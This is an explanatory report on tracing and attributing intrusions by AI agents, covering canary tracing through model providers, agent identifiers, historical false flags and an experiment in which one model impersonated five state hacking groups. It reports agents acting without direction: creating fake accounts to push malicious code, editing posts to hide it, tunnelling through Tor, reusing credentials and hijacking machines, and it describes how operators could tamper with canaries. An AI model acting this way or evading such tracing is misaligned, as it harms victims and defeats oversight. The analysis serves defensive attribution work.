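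A newer kind of trap may stay effective for longer because it doesn't need the agent to obey planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoy services that require something informative, such as a short written explanation of a change, before they release a password or key. The researchers compare the wording with samples from known models. In tests on two traps with 15 candidate models, combining what the agents declared about themselves with how they behaved identified the right model 90–92% of the time. A separate test identified which of four programs was running the agent in 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing still contained useful clues.

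These results show that agents leave characteristic traces even without the obvious mistakes. They don't show how well the method separates agents from people, because every attacker in the tests was an agent. A person who had a chatbot write the explanation would leave that model's style as well. The classifier also picks the closest match among the models it was built to recognize, so it would need new samples whenever developers release another model. And an investigator who identified the model would still not know who had used it or what they had asked it to do.

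The agent's instructions and its record of commands should remain useful as evidence even when every attacker uses AI. But investigators can read them only after finding the computer the agent ran on or the company that provided its model.

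## Tracing an agent to the account, model or computer behind it

When an AI agent breaks into a system, it leaves evidence in at least two places, and usually nobody can see both. The victim sees what the agent did on the machines it broke into. The model provider, the company that runs the agent's model, sees the model's input and output text and the customer account behind each request, but its records of the attack are mixed in with every other customer's.

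*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to join the two sets of evidence. The researchers think agents use the same networks and accounts as human attackers and leave much the same traces, so they aren't inherently more anonymous. They accept that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. But each case needs its own investigation across several organisations, and they worry that agents may produce cases faster than people can work through them. Hugging Face and OpenAI joined their evidence in July 2026, but only after each had begun investigating for its own reasons.

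The evidence can also be split among three parties. In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent that created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to push malicious code on a real project. The law firm Lowenstein describes what each party could contribute. GitHub had the accounts and posts. The Institute had its own records of the test, but only a summary of the model's reasoning from the model provider, which it warned might be less faithful than the original. The agent had also edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so the public page was no longer a reliable record of what it had written.

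### How canary tracing works

Chocron and colleagues propose putting a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it, and then having the provider search its records for the canary. If a hospital found an intruder on its file server and suspected an AI agent, the protocol would work as follows.

1. The hospital reports the intruder to an authorised body, such as a police unit. The police put a file on the server with a random code in its name. When the agent lists the files, the code becomes part of the text that its model reads.
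2. The police note when the agent listed the files, say 14:03, and send the code to every participating provider, along with a window of a few minutes around that time.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in that window. (A session is one run of an agent, such as one conversation or one attempt at a task.) The search takes place inside the company, so the police don't see other customers' text.
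4. A provider that finds the code knows which session and account it came from. It can warn the customer, suspend the account or preserve the records, and it can identify the customer to the police through the proper legal process.

The police have to put the canary where the agent will come across it. If the agent answers messages, they can simply write to it. Otherwise, they have to guess from its past actions where it will go next. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

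A random file name is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call "lexical". Any passage works if it is long enough and appears in no other session in the window. A victim could therefore try text that the agent has already read, such as an unusual error message in the victim's logs. That might allow a trace after the intrusion, if both sides had kept their records.

Exact text is no use if it changes on the way to the model. Speech-recognition software may mishear a reference code, or an agent may summarise a long conversation to save space. An operator who doesn't want to be traced can also change the text deliberately. To trace such operators, Chocron and colleagues propose "semantic" canaries, which consist of meaning, style or structure rather than particular words. A web page might read like a charity's site and include a photo gallery and a members' forum. Many pages have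 one of these features, so the provider searches for a particular combination. In the web tests the list had 28 features, which gives 98,280 ways to choose five. The method can work even if the operator knows the whole list, as long as the choice stays secret. The features are also meant to be ones the agent needs to understand, so that removing them makes it worse at its job.

### Detection rates and false matches

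Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 artificial exchanges of twelve turns each and put the canaries in the human side. For web pages, they marked 10,000 real pages from a public archive and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they built an agent on a small open-weight model and gave it fifteen exercises that each required it to exploit a flawed website to find a hidden string. No provider searched its real customers' records in any of these tests.

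Exact-text canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody interfered. The search recovered every code the researchers put in a conversation or in a hacking exercise's responses. On web pages, ordinary processing sometimes removed a code before the model could read it. Visible codes still reached the model more than 60% of the time when another language model first extracted the page's content.

The table gives the results for semantic canaries with five planted features. The provider counted a session as a match if it detected at least four of them, or at least three for conversations.

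| Setting | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | Found after tampering by an operator without the list | Found after tampering by an operator with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 83.1% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 92.9% | 71.4% |

Even a low false-match rate can flag many innocent sessions. If 10,000 innocent sessions were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would flag 150 of them along with the one the police wanted, and a rate of 10.6% would flag 1,060. A stricter test shortens the list but misses more agents. With nine features planted and six required for a match, false matches in conversations fell to 0.20%, or 20 sessions in 10,000, while detection fell to 79.0%. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list of candidates for the provider's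 staff to review. A second canary could shorten the list further. If the errors were independent, only about two of the 150 innocent sessions would match both times. But the errors may well be related, because a customer whose agent handles similar material all day could match repeatedly.

The detection rates also deserve caution. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data, and the researchers didn't control for length. The false-match rate for hacking is based on only 150 sessions.

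Tampering reduced detection most in conversations, where an operator who knew the list of features cut it from 96.4% to 19.2%. A short message has fewer places to carry a feature than a web page, which repeats its subject in headings, menus and text. With more features planted, nine in each conversation, the provider still found 84.7% after the same kind of tampering.

In the hacking exercises with seven planted features, the agent's success rate fell from 31% to 9% when the operator tampered with what it read. This evidence is noisy, though. With five features, the agent did slightly better with tampering than without it (25.0% against 21.4%), probably because there were so few sessions. An operator who knew the provider's matching rule could block every possible match, but only by making the agent discard 84.0% of innocent conversations, 45.9% of innocent web pages or 42.7% of innocent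 hacking sessions.

The work required for a search depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the provider's archive. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 documents, the time needed to find exact text grew in proportion to the number of documents. A semantic search is more demanding because the provider has to run a classifier on every session in the window and keep the material for that classifier until a request arrives. Chocron and colleagues conclude that the search would scale to a large provider. That is plausible for exact text, but they extrapolate from a small sample.

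Canaries look most promising for undirected agents, because an operator who never ordered an attack has no reason to tamper with what the agent reads. The agent itself would ordinarily have to read a canary before it could decide to avoid it, and by then the text would be in the provider's log. But somebody has to notice the intrusion and ask for a search, and nobody seems to have noticed the agent on the Medicare website. Providers would have to search their own test runs as well as their customers' sessions, or they would miss cases like the one at Hugging Face. The protocol is still only a proposal, and it depends on every major provider taking part.

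### Monitoring by providers and operators

Providers already monitor how customers use their models, which is how Anthropic discovered GTG-1002. Monitoring begins with the account, so the provider knows at once which customer to investigate and then has to work out who the victims are. Monitoring works badly when the requests look innocent or the safeguards are off. The AI Security Institute ran its test without the provider's cybersecurity safeguards so that it could measure everything the agent could do.

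On 28 July, three days after the activity began, the Institute's own monitoring flagged traffic leaving a research system through Tor, a network that conceals where a connection comes from. An anonymity tool can therefore make traffic more conspicuous to whoever runs the machine. According to Lowenstein, the Institute contained the activity within about an hour.

Old records can reveal intrusions that nobody noticed. After OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions, the earliest from April, that none of the three victims had detected. Anthropic had the models' full reasoning for those runs, but a provider may not keep its customers' text for as long. Chocron and colleagues assume only that providers hold such logs for a limited time. Once providers delete the logs, investigators have nothing to match a canary against.

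### Identifiers for agents

Another approach is to give each agent an identifier that leads to its owner. Companies sell systems that register a client's agents and tie each one to a responsible person or organisation. Voluntary schemes also exist, such as the "Know Your Agent" framework in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). But there is no common system. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the US government had no unified way to identify agents even across its own agencies.

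Standards bodies were still working on the basics in late 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, had reached only general principles, published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. One difficulty was that an identifier might refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The difference is crucial for attribution because thousands of customers may run the same software.

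Even a precise identifier may point to the wrong agent. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which fetches sensitive data through an outside service. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the task. Agents can also use each other's credentials. In the AI Security Institute's test, several agents reportedly reused credentials that earlier agents had left behind.

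Flanagan's main concern is privacy. If websites could link the activities of one person's agents, they might learn about a medical condition or a secret search for a new job. China has built a national system that tries to prevent this by dividing the information between two government agencies. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), some of whose authors work for organisations that run the system, explains that a person proves their identity once and then registers each agent. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is but not which agents they own. The State Information Center can link the agents to a pseudonym but doesn't know whose it is. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know.

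The barrier between the agencies is institutional rather than mathematical, so a state that controls both can combine their records. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the registered owner could be a front for someone else. They wrote before the public launch, which was due in the third quarter of 2026, and report no results from real use.

Identifiers of any design do little against break-ins, because an intruder who gets in through a flaw doesn't have to show one. They should be more useful when an agent with legitimate access misuses it, since the service can demand an identifier before accepting each request. The Chinese system allows services to do this but doesn't require them to.

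### Customer checks, payments and duties to report

An agent needs computing power, so companies that rent it out could help to identify operators. Some researchers have proposed that these companies check their customers' identities as banks do. The closest measure in recent US law is an export control that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

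The rule gives data centres a reason to find out who their customers are and who owns them. But it applies only above 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. A customer who rents a few machines to run one agent falls far below that. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule presents it as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on the chips, not as a tool for attribution (BIS, 2026).

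Paying for a model, a server or a web address leaves a record. Such records helped prosecutors link the GRU officers' accounts in 2018, and they can also help link the accounts of an agent's operator. But the person they identify may be the victim of a stolen card or login. Investigators would then have to examine the connections to the account to find out who was using it.

Reporting could save investigators much of this work, but in the United States it remains largely voluntary. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), issued in October, sets out ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They include preserving evidence, setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. The guidance covers significant actions an agent takes without instructions from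 its operator or an attacker, which is close to the idea of an undirected agent.

An inbound channel of this kind would have given Hugging Face somewhere to send its evidence, although it would still have had to guess which developers to ask. Responsibilities between companies are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of duties among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

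### Three places an agent could run

How far any of these methods can help depends mainly on where the agent's model runs.

| Where the model runs | Records that may remain | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| On a provider's service | Text in and out of the model, account, payments, login addresses | The model provider |
| On rented computers, using an open-weight model | Customer account, payments, connection records; transcripts on the disk | The hosting company; the operator |
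| On hijacked computers, using a copied model | Connection logs, unusual workloads, files on the disk; signs of the original copying | Many unwitting owners; the model's developer |

Suppose an agent running on a provider's service steals files from a hospital. Once investigators have found the right account, they can answer nearly every question from the provider's records. The records should include the agent's instructions, because the model has to read them, and may show whether anybody told the agent to attack. An operator who used a false name and a stolen card would be harder to identify, but the provider could still cut off the agent and keep the evidence. If the operator reached the model through a reseller, investigators might need records from both companies.

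If the operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers, no model provider has a copy of the text to search for a canary. Investigators have to trace the attack as they would a human hacker's, from the address in the hospital's logs to the hosting company and then to the customer. The hosting company would normally know who rented the machine and when it was running, but not what the model was reading.

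The rented machine's disk may still hold transcripts like those Gruber and Hilgert recovered. If the police had planted a canary at the hospital and found it in one, they would have good evidence that they had the right machine. But they would have to reach the machine before the operator deleted it. The machines in the Hugging Face intrusion lasted only a short time, and a request to a hosting company in another country can take much longer.

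An attack is hardest to trace when it comes from a copied model running on hijacked computers. Someone might have stolen the model from its developer, or an agent might have copied it without permission. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model or run one without monitoring. There may be no customer account or payment by the operator to trace. The address in the hospital's logs belongs to another victim, whose own logs may lead to a third. The owners may be in different countries, may not know about the intrusion and may already have deleted their logs. If nobody ordered the attack, investigators could follow the whole chain correctly and still not find a culprit.

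But even this agent has to run on physical machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte, and copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. A transfer of that size may appear in the logs of both the developer that lost the model and the network that received it. If the model had never been released, few companies could have built it, and its developer might recognise its style.

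A large model also needs specialised chips, which are expensive and usually already in use. If an agent uses them without permission, the owner may notice slower jobs, higher electricity use or a larger cloud bill. Alibaba noticed its agent's mining, but owners sometimes miss such signs, as with the hijacked AI servers that Zenity described. Stealing computing power also shifts the cost to someone else, who then has a reason to complain. If the agent buys servers or web addresses instead, it creates payment records, and stealing the money for them leaves another trail.

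Those traces lead to machines rather than to a name. If investigators found one of the machines while it was still running, its disk might contain the agent's instructions and transcripts, and its connections could lead to other copies of the agent. Investigators would then have much the same evidence as they would from a rented computer, except for the customer's name.

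## How an AI-run intrusion could be blamed on people or states

Investigators who can trace an agent only as far as hijacked machines may still name a culprit based on the agent's methods or on who had a motive. They could be wrong for three reasons. They may assume that a person ordered the intrusion, because people ordered nearly every intrusion they have investigated. The agent's methods may happen to resemble those of a known threat group. Or someone, possibly the agent itself, may have planted a false flag.

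Investigators can assume a human is responsible even when no coincidence or deception points to one. Hugging Face and Alibaba both overlooked at first the possibility that an AI agent was acting without human direction, but neither accused anyone, so the mistake did little harm. A victim with a known enemy might be less careful. If a defence ministry found an agent in its network during a border dispute, it would suspect the other country before examining the logs.

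An AI-run intrusion is likely to resemble the work of a known group, because many groups use the same techniques. MITRE, a US non-profit, publishes a catalogue called ATT&CK of the techniques each known threat group uses, and the groups' lists overlap heavily. An agent that guesses passwords and then logs in with them matches part of several groups' lists, so an analyst looking for a match will probably find one.

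Planting false evidence takes intent. An agent that nobody told to break in, and that is only looking for a statistic, has no reason to frame anybody. A person who orders an AI-run intrusion may have a reason, and so may an agent trying to avoid identification. The best evidence on how well false flags work comes from attacks by humans.

### TV5Monde and the "Cyber Caliphate"

On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate, put Islamic State propaganda on the network's website and social media accounts, and published what they said were the identity papers of French soldiers' relatives. SecurityWeek's *France TV Cyberattack Probe Focused on ‘Russian Hackers’* reports that TV5Monde took 18 hours to resume full operations and that the authorities called the attack a likely "terrorist act".

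The disguise consisted mainly of a name and some propaganda, but it fit recent events. According to BuzzFeed News' *Experts Say Russians May Have Posed As ISIS To Hack French TV*, the Cyber Caliphate had claimed responsibility in January for taking over a US military Twitter account, and Islamic State had released a video praising its hackers hours before the attack on TV5Monde.

By 9 June, 62 days after the attack, a judicial source had told reporters that the investigation had turned to APT28, the threat group that US prosecutors later tied to the GRU. FireEye told BuzzFeed News that the website where the Cyber Caliphate had posted its stolen data was in the same block of internet addresses as known APT28 servers, and used the same server and registrar as APT28 had in the past. The address block alone would be weak evidence, since hosting companies rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated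 customers. Investigators also had malware from the network's machines, and The Moscow Times (2015) reported that FireEye and another security company, Trend Micro, both traced a sample to APT28. Even so, a Trend Micro vice president thought that Russians and real Islamic State sympathisers might each have broken in.

The attackers prepared the sabotage of TV5Monde more carefully than their disguise. *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (2017), a summary of a talk by the French cybersecurity agency, dates their first entry to 23 January, 75 days before the broadcasts stopped. They left a remote-control program on one machine but never ran it. The summary calls it a decoy, although the agency wasn't sure why it was there.

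The false flag misdirected the public investigation for about two months, but official confirmation took much longer. In October 2018 the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* listed "CyberCaliphate" among names associated with the GRU but did not mention TV5Monde. On 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack, the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* formally blamed the GRU for the sabotage.

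### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

The makers of Olympic Destroyer put more work into deceiving specialists. After the malware disrupted the Winter Games on 9 February 2018, security companies reported conflicting evidence about its origin, according to Securelist's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. Within three days, Intezer reported links to Chinese groups. Recorded Future saw similarities to the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean group, but did not name a culprit. Cisco's Talos team noticed techniques that NotPetya had also used. Microsoft announced a finding and then withdrew it.

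The most convincing false clue was a hidden record that Microsoft's development tools leave inside a program, listing the tools that built it. On 13 February, Kaspersky found that the record in Olympic Destroyer's file-destroying component exactly matched one in a Lazarus sample and no other file the company knew of. But the record listed much older tools than those used to build the code around it. Kaspersky concluded that someone had deliberately copied it from the Lazarus sample. The company also found a second version of the component with a genuine record. That version was timestamped shortly after the attack began, which suggests that the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the forged record.

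Other details didn't fit either. Lazarus protected parts of its malware with passwords of 30 characters or more, while the password in Olympic Destroyer was "123". North Korea also had little reason to sabotage a ceremony that Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. This weak motive gave investigators a reason to check again, whereas motive had helped to mislead investigators of the TV5Monde attack.

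Kaspersky has given differing accounts of how it reacted. On Securelist, it wrote that the match seemed too good to be true from the beginning. In a press release, it said that the match and other similarities had led its researchers to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible, and that they changed their minds after investigating on site in South Korea and checking the record by hand. TMCnet (2018) carried the release on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. If the release is right, the forgery fooled some of the industry's best-equipped analysts for part of that time. Analysts who had only the file and an automatic comparison tool might have believed it for longer.

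Exposing the forgery did not show who had made it. Kaspersky noted that the attackers used hosting services that Sofacy, another name for APT28, had used before, but said that someone might be framing Sofacy too. It added that Lazarus had planted clues pointing to Russia in its own attacks on banks. Cisco Talos wrote in February 2018 that the evidence available without traditional intelligence sources was contradictory. US officials seem to have had such sources, since their private view reached the press before Kaspersky revealed the forgery. When US prosecutors brought charges in 2020, they placed the attackers in Unit 74455, which analysts track as Sandworm or APT44. Blaming APT28 would therefore have identified the right agency but the wrong unit.

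### Turla's use of Iranian hackers' servers

The hacking group Turla used another group's real tools and servers, which is harder to expose than a forgery. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) links Turla to Russia's FSB. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency disclosed that Turla had broken into the servers of Iranian hackers, taken their tools and data, and used them to attack other organisations, mainly in the Middle East. The Iranians almost certainly did not know. A victim who correctly traced the tools and servers to Iran would still have been wrong about who was using them.

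No government is known to have publicly blamed Iran for any of these intrusions. The British agency at first attributed two of the tools to Turla, in November 2017, and only later concluded that Iranians had very likely made them. Investigators told the two groups apart by comparing activity at different victims. In some cases, an address associated with the Iranians had installed a tool, and servers associated with Turla had later connected to the same copy. The joint disclosure came almost two years after the first British advisory.

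Turla may have wanted the Iranians' access and stolen data more than the disguise, so this may not have been a deliberate false flag. Similarly, OpenAI's agents worked through other people's accounts in July 2026 because those accounts were available. If an agent took over a server that a government's hackers were already using, even without knowing whose it was, investigators could correctly trace the attack to that server and then blame the government.

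### Why successful false flags are missing from the record

Investigators exposed all three of these deceptions, but a false flag that still works appears in the record as a solved case attributed to the wrong party. If attackers had planted twenty false flags and investigators had exposed twelve, the public would know of twelve failures and no successes, just as if attackers had planted only those twelve. The known cases therefore can't provide a success rate, and the time investigators took to expose them is a poor guide to how long an unexposed false flag might last.

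The exposed cases also attracted unusually thorough investigations. For TV5Monde, the French agency assembled a team with nine specialist roles, collected about 13 terabytes of disk and memory copies, and spent months analyzing them. Lindsay's argument implies that a crude false flag against a small company might never be exposed.

A false flag can also be useful without fooling an intelligence agency. The Cipher Brief argues that the aim may be to weaken public confidence in attribution, and with it the political will to respond. Cisco Talos, writing about Olympic Destroyer, says that once outside analysts have published mistaken theories based on planted clues, the real culprit can cite those theories when it denies an accusation.

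### One AI model posing as five threat groups

Imitating a threat group convincingly used to require people who knew its methods well. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do it from a written description. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that developed the agent software and one of the two defending models.

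The attacker was always the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave it five identities: APT28, APT29 and APT44 from Russia, APT41 from China, and Lazarus from North Korea. They based each identity on MITRE's catalogue and wrote several pages describing the group's aims, habits and favourite techniques. On each network, the operator's instructions were the same for all five identities.

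The agents attacked two simulated networks. One had about 20 machines and resembled a technology company's network. The other, which the researchers call the military scenario, had about 15 machines and belonged to a healthcare provider and a government agency. An AI defender started work 30 minutes before each attack. The researchers ran 20 experiments, one for each combination of five identities, two networks and two defending models. Each experiment lasted about six hours.

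All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, and the agents took full control of 2 to 12 machines. The ten attacks on the other network failed or stalled, largely because that network's design kept intruders from moving between its parts. For the company network, the researchers compared the techniques they had observed with those officially listed for the group whose identity the agent had been given.

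| Assigned identity | Techniques observed | Of these, on the group's official list |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 (80%) |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 (71%) |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 (60%) |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 (55%) |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that the agents could plausibly pass for the real groups, so anyone with a capable model can now imitate a state's hackers, and analysts can no longer rely on technique profiles to identify attackers.

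These percentages don't support such a strong conclusion. They measure the share of the agent's behaviour that was on the list, so an agent that used a single listed technique and nothing else would score 100%. Across all 20 experiments, the agents used only 4–34% of the listed techniques that were possible on the simulated networks. The researchers write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles".

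The study also doesn't report how well each agent matched the lists of the other four groups. Some overlap was certain, because all five lists include exploiting a public-facing application, using valid accounts and searching files for passwords. If the agent posing as APT44 had matched APT41's list just as well, its 60% would be no evidence that it had imitated APT44. The main experiments didn't include an agent without an assigned identity, which would have shown how much of the overlap came from imitation. The same model also drafted the technique labels from the logs before a person checked them, and it may have labeled ambiguous steps to suit the assigned group.

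Above all, no analyst tried to attribute the attacks. An analyst would have looked beyond the list of techniques, and much of the other evidence was missing or wrong. The researchers report that the agents deployed no custom malware, did not encrypt their control channels and did not try to hide their traces. The Lazarus clues in Olympic Destroyer had been in its custom malware. The agents were also noisy, and the defenders noticed the two "APT29" attacks on the company network after about 35 minutes and two hours, mostly because of failed logins and alerts from monitoring scripts. The real APT29, the group behind SolarWinds, can stay hidden for months.

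The experiments are better evidence that attacks by the same AI model look alike. All 20 attacks began by scanning for weaknesses, mapping the network's services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten attacks on the company network, the agents took over the defenders' management software, although none of the descriptions had suggested it. Differences between the identities appeared only after an attack had got far into the network.

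An analyst who saw only the opening of such an attack could not have told which group the agent was imitating. A careful analyst would report that the culprit was unknown rather than blame the wrong group, and might even recognise the shared pattern as a sign of an AI agent. The similarity may also be specific to this model and software. In preliminary tests with different agent software, the researchers reproduced the distinctive traits of only two of the five groups.

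For undirected agents, the similarity matters more than the imitation, because nobody would have told such an agent to pose as APT28. The experiments don't show whether an agent that is only trying to finish a task would look like any particular group. They do suggest that agents make deliberate framing easier. An operator could have an agent copy a group's published habits and then add the missing pieces by hand, such as a fragment of that group's malware.

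### How the odds change with the evidence

Investigators could reason correctly and still blame a state for an undirected AI agent's intrusion. Suppose a ministry is hacked, and a state hostile to it has a well-known threat group. Before looking at the evidence, the investigators give a 60% chance that this group broke in, a 39% chance that other people did, and a 1% chance that an undirected AI agent did.

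They then find that the intruder's methods match the group's technique profile. They would expect such a match 80% of the time if the group was responsible, 10% of the time if other people were, and 30% of the time if an undirected agent was, because agents rely on widely published techniques. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a match gives 0.48, 0.039 and 0.003, which add up to 0.522. By Bayes' theorem, the agent's probability is therefore 0.003 divided by 0.522, or about 0.6%.

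Next they find convincing signs that an AI agent chose the steps of the attack. In this example, an agent acting without human direction would always leave such signs, but people would leave them only if they had used an agent. The value of the evidence therefore depends on how many human attackers use agents.

| Who was responsible | Before the evidence | After the technique match | After signs of an agent, if 1% of human attackers use one | After signs of an agent, if 50% do |
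|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary's threat group | 60% | 92.0% | 58.6% | 91.4% |
| Other people | 39% | 7.5% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| Nobody: an undirected agent | 1% | 0.6% | 36.6% | 1.1% |

If only 1% of human attackers use agents, the signs raise the probability of an undirected agent from 0.6% to 37%. The state's group is still the most likely culprit, but investigators who named it would be wrong about two times in five. If half do, the same signs raise that probability to only 1.1%. As criminals and spies adopt agents, proof that a machine ran the attack becomes almost useless as evidence that nobody ordered it. An undirected agent would also be easier to mistake for a state's agent.

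The starting figure of 1% is the hardest to justify, because nobody has a reliable count of undirected intrusions. If it were 10%, and the other two explanations were reduced in proportion, the final probability would be about 11% instead of 1.1%, assuming half of human attackers use agents. Analysts who never list a hypothesis, a mistake Heuer warned about, in effect give it a starting probability of zero, and no amount of evidence can then raise it.

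If other people could easily use agents to copy the group's profile, so that their attacks matched it 40% of the time instead of 10%, the match would put the probability that the group was responsible at 75% rather than 92%. Balassone and colleagues expect this kind of damage. It would weaken the case against the state, but almost all of the suspicion would move to other people, and the probability for the undirected agent would stay below 1%.

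Records from the agent's side could help much more to correct the error. Suppose investigators recover what look like the agent's complete instructions and find no order to attack. They might expect this result 90% of the time if nobody had ordered the attack, and 1% of the time if somebody had, since an operator could have removed the order. Even if half of human attackers use agents, this finding would raise the probability that an undirected agent was responsible from 1.1% to 51%.

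The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but real evidence may not be. A state group that switches to AI agents may also stop matching its profile, because the agents have their own habits. Investigators would then have to estimate how often that group's AI-run intrusions match the profile, and they may have very few examples.

### Whether AI tools attribute attacks reliably

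Analysts who face more intrusions will probably leave more of the matching to AI tools. Rani and Shukla tested AURA, their system of cooperating AI agents, on 30 threat reports that were too recent to have been in the models' training data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o making the final choice, AURA named the right group in 63% of cases and the right country in 87%. It did better on countries because it sometimes confused groups from the same country. It confused the Russian groups APT28 and APT29, and the North Korean groups Lazarus and Kimsuky. A government deciding how to respond to another state might be able to tolerate such mistakes.

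The test was fairly easy, however. An answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of three attempts. The researchers took the inputs from finished reports, in which human analysts had already separated the relevant evidence from the rest. They treated the culprit named in each report as the correct answer, so the score measures agreement with those analysts, including any mistakes they made. Every case also involved a known group, so the test left out the newcomers that AURA can't name.

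AI tools are worse at detecting false flags than at linking evidence to threat actors. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, compared 15 models on a wide range of analysts' tasks. GPT-5 was the best at both, with 89% accuracy in linking evidence to threat actors but an F1 score of only 0.68 out of 1 in detecting false flags. The lowest F1 score for detecting false flags was 0.29. F1 combines the share of a model's alarms that were correct with the share of real false flags that it found.

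Meng and colleagues identify three broad causes of failure across the tasks. Models treat superficial similarities as meaningful, for example by taking the use of a common tool as evidence of a particular group. They also make mistakes when sources contradict each other and when a threat is unlike those they know. An undirected agent could cause all three problems, since it uses common tools, may lead to conflicting reports and doesn't fit the usual categories. Balassone and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, who found that language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions.

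The models in these tests are at least a year old, and current ones may well do better. But a better model would still be limited by the evidence analysts gave it. Kaspersky exposed the forgery in Olympic Destroyer by examining the program itself. A model given only a list of matching features would have found a perfect match with Lazarus, however well it reasoned.

Errors can also enter before attribution begins, when software extracts names and techniques from reports. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026) examined how language models handled this task on 315 real documents. In 65.6% of the false entries, the model had copied a real name or technique from a passage about background rather than the attack in question. Only 1.2% of the false entries were invented. A report on Olympic Destroyer, for example, has to mention Lazarus and several Chinese groups to explain why they were suspected.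 Software that recorded them all as culprits would enter the false flag in the database as fact, and the next tool might treat it as evidence.

Other researchers are trying to link attacks by different agents to the same campaign without first naming anyone. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a method that compares every pair of sessions. Given one related and one unrelated pair, the method scored the related pair higher about 82% of the time. But the full test had 1,999,000 pairs, of which only 1,728 were related. Two of the 20 highest-ranked pairs were related, which is over a hundred times better than chance but would still give an investigator 18 false leads. The paper recommends narrowing down the candidates before comparing them, for example to sessions from the same period.

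## Whether misattribution could bring states into conflict

A wrong name in a security company's report does little harm unless a government acts on it. Before a mistake about an AI-run intrusion could bring two states into conflict, five things would have to happen:

1. The intrusion does serious harm.
2. Officials suspect a state that had nothing to do with it.
3. They become confident enough to act.
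4. They respond with force, such as an air strike or a destructive cyberattack, rather than with a protest or sanctions.
5. The accused state retaliates.

A wrongly accused government would want to prove the accuser wrong before fighting it, so misattribution wouldn't automatically lead to conflict. If the government's own agencies or companies used AI agents, it would also need time to find out whether one of those agents was responsible, so its first denial might not be very convincing.

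### Catalytic war and Solar Sunrise

Cold War strategists worried about a deliberate version of this mistake. In a catalytic war, a third party sets two states against each other, for instance by attacking one and making the other look guilty. The American strategist Herman Kahn discussed this in 1960 as one way a nuclear war might begin. It was hard to see who could do it, because the third party would have needed a nuclear weapon and a way to hide where it came from. The source of a cyberattack is easier to hide. As William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2010, a missile "comes with a return address", while a computer virus generally does not.

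Someone who wanted two states to fight could use an AI agent to provoke them, choosing a tense moment and planting evidence against one of them. An undirected AI agent could start a conflict only by accident, if it did serious damage while the victim was already expecting an attack from someone else.

A similar accident happened in 1998, with teenagers in place of the agent. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the case. The US Defense Department discovered intruders taking sensitive data from military networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq over UN weapons inspections. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi. The department's investigation, called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a "strike team" to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three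 teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

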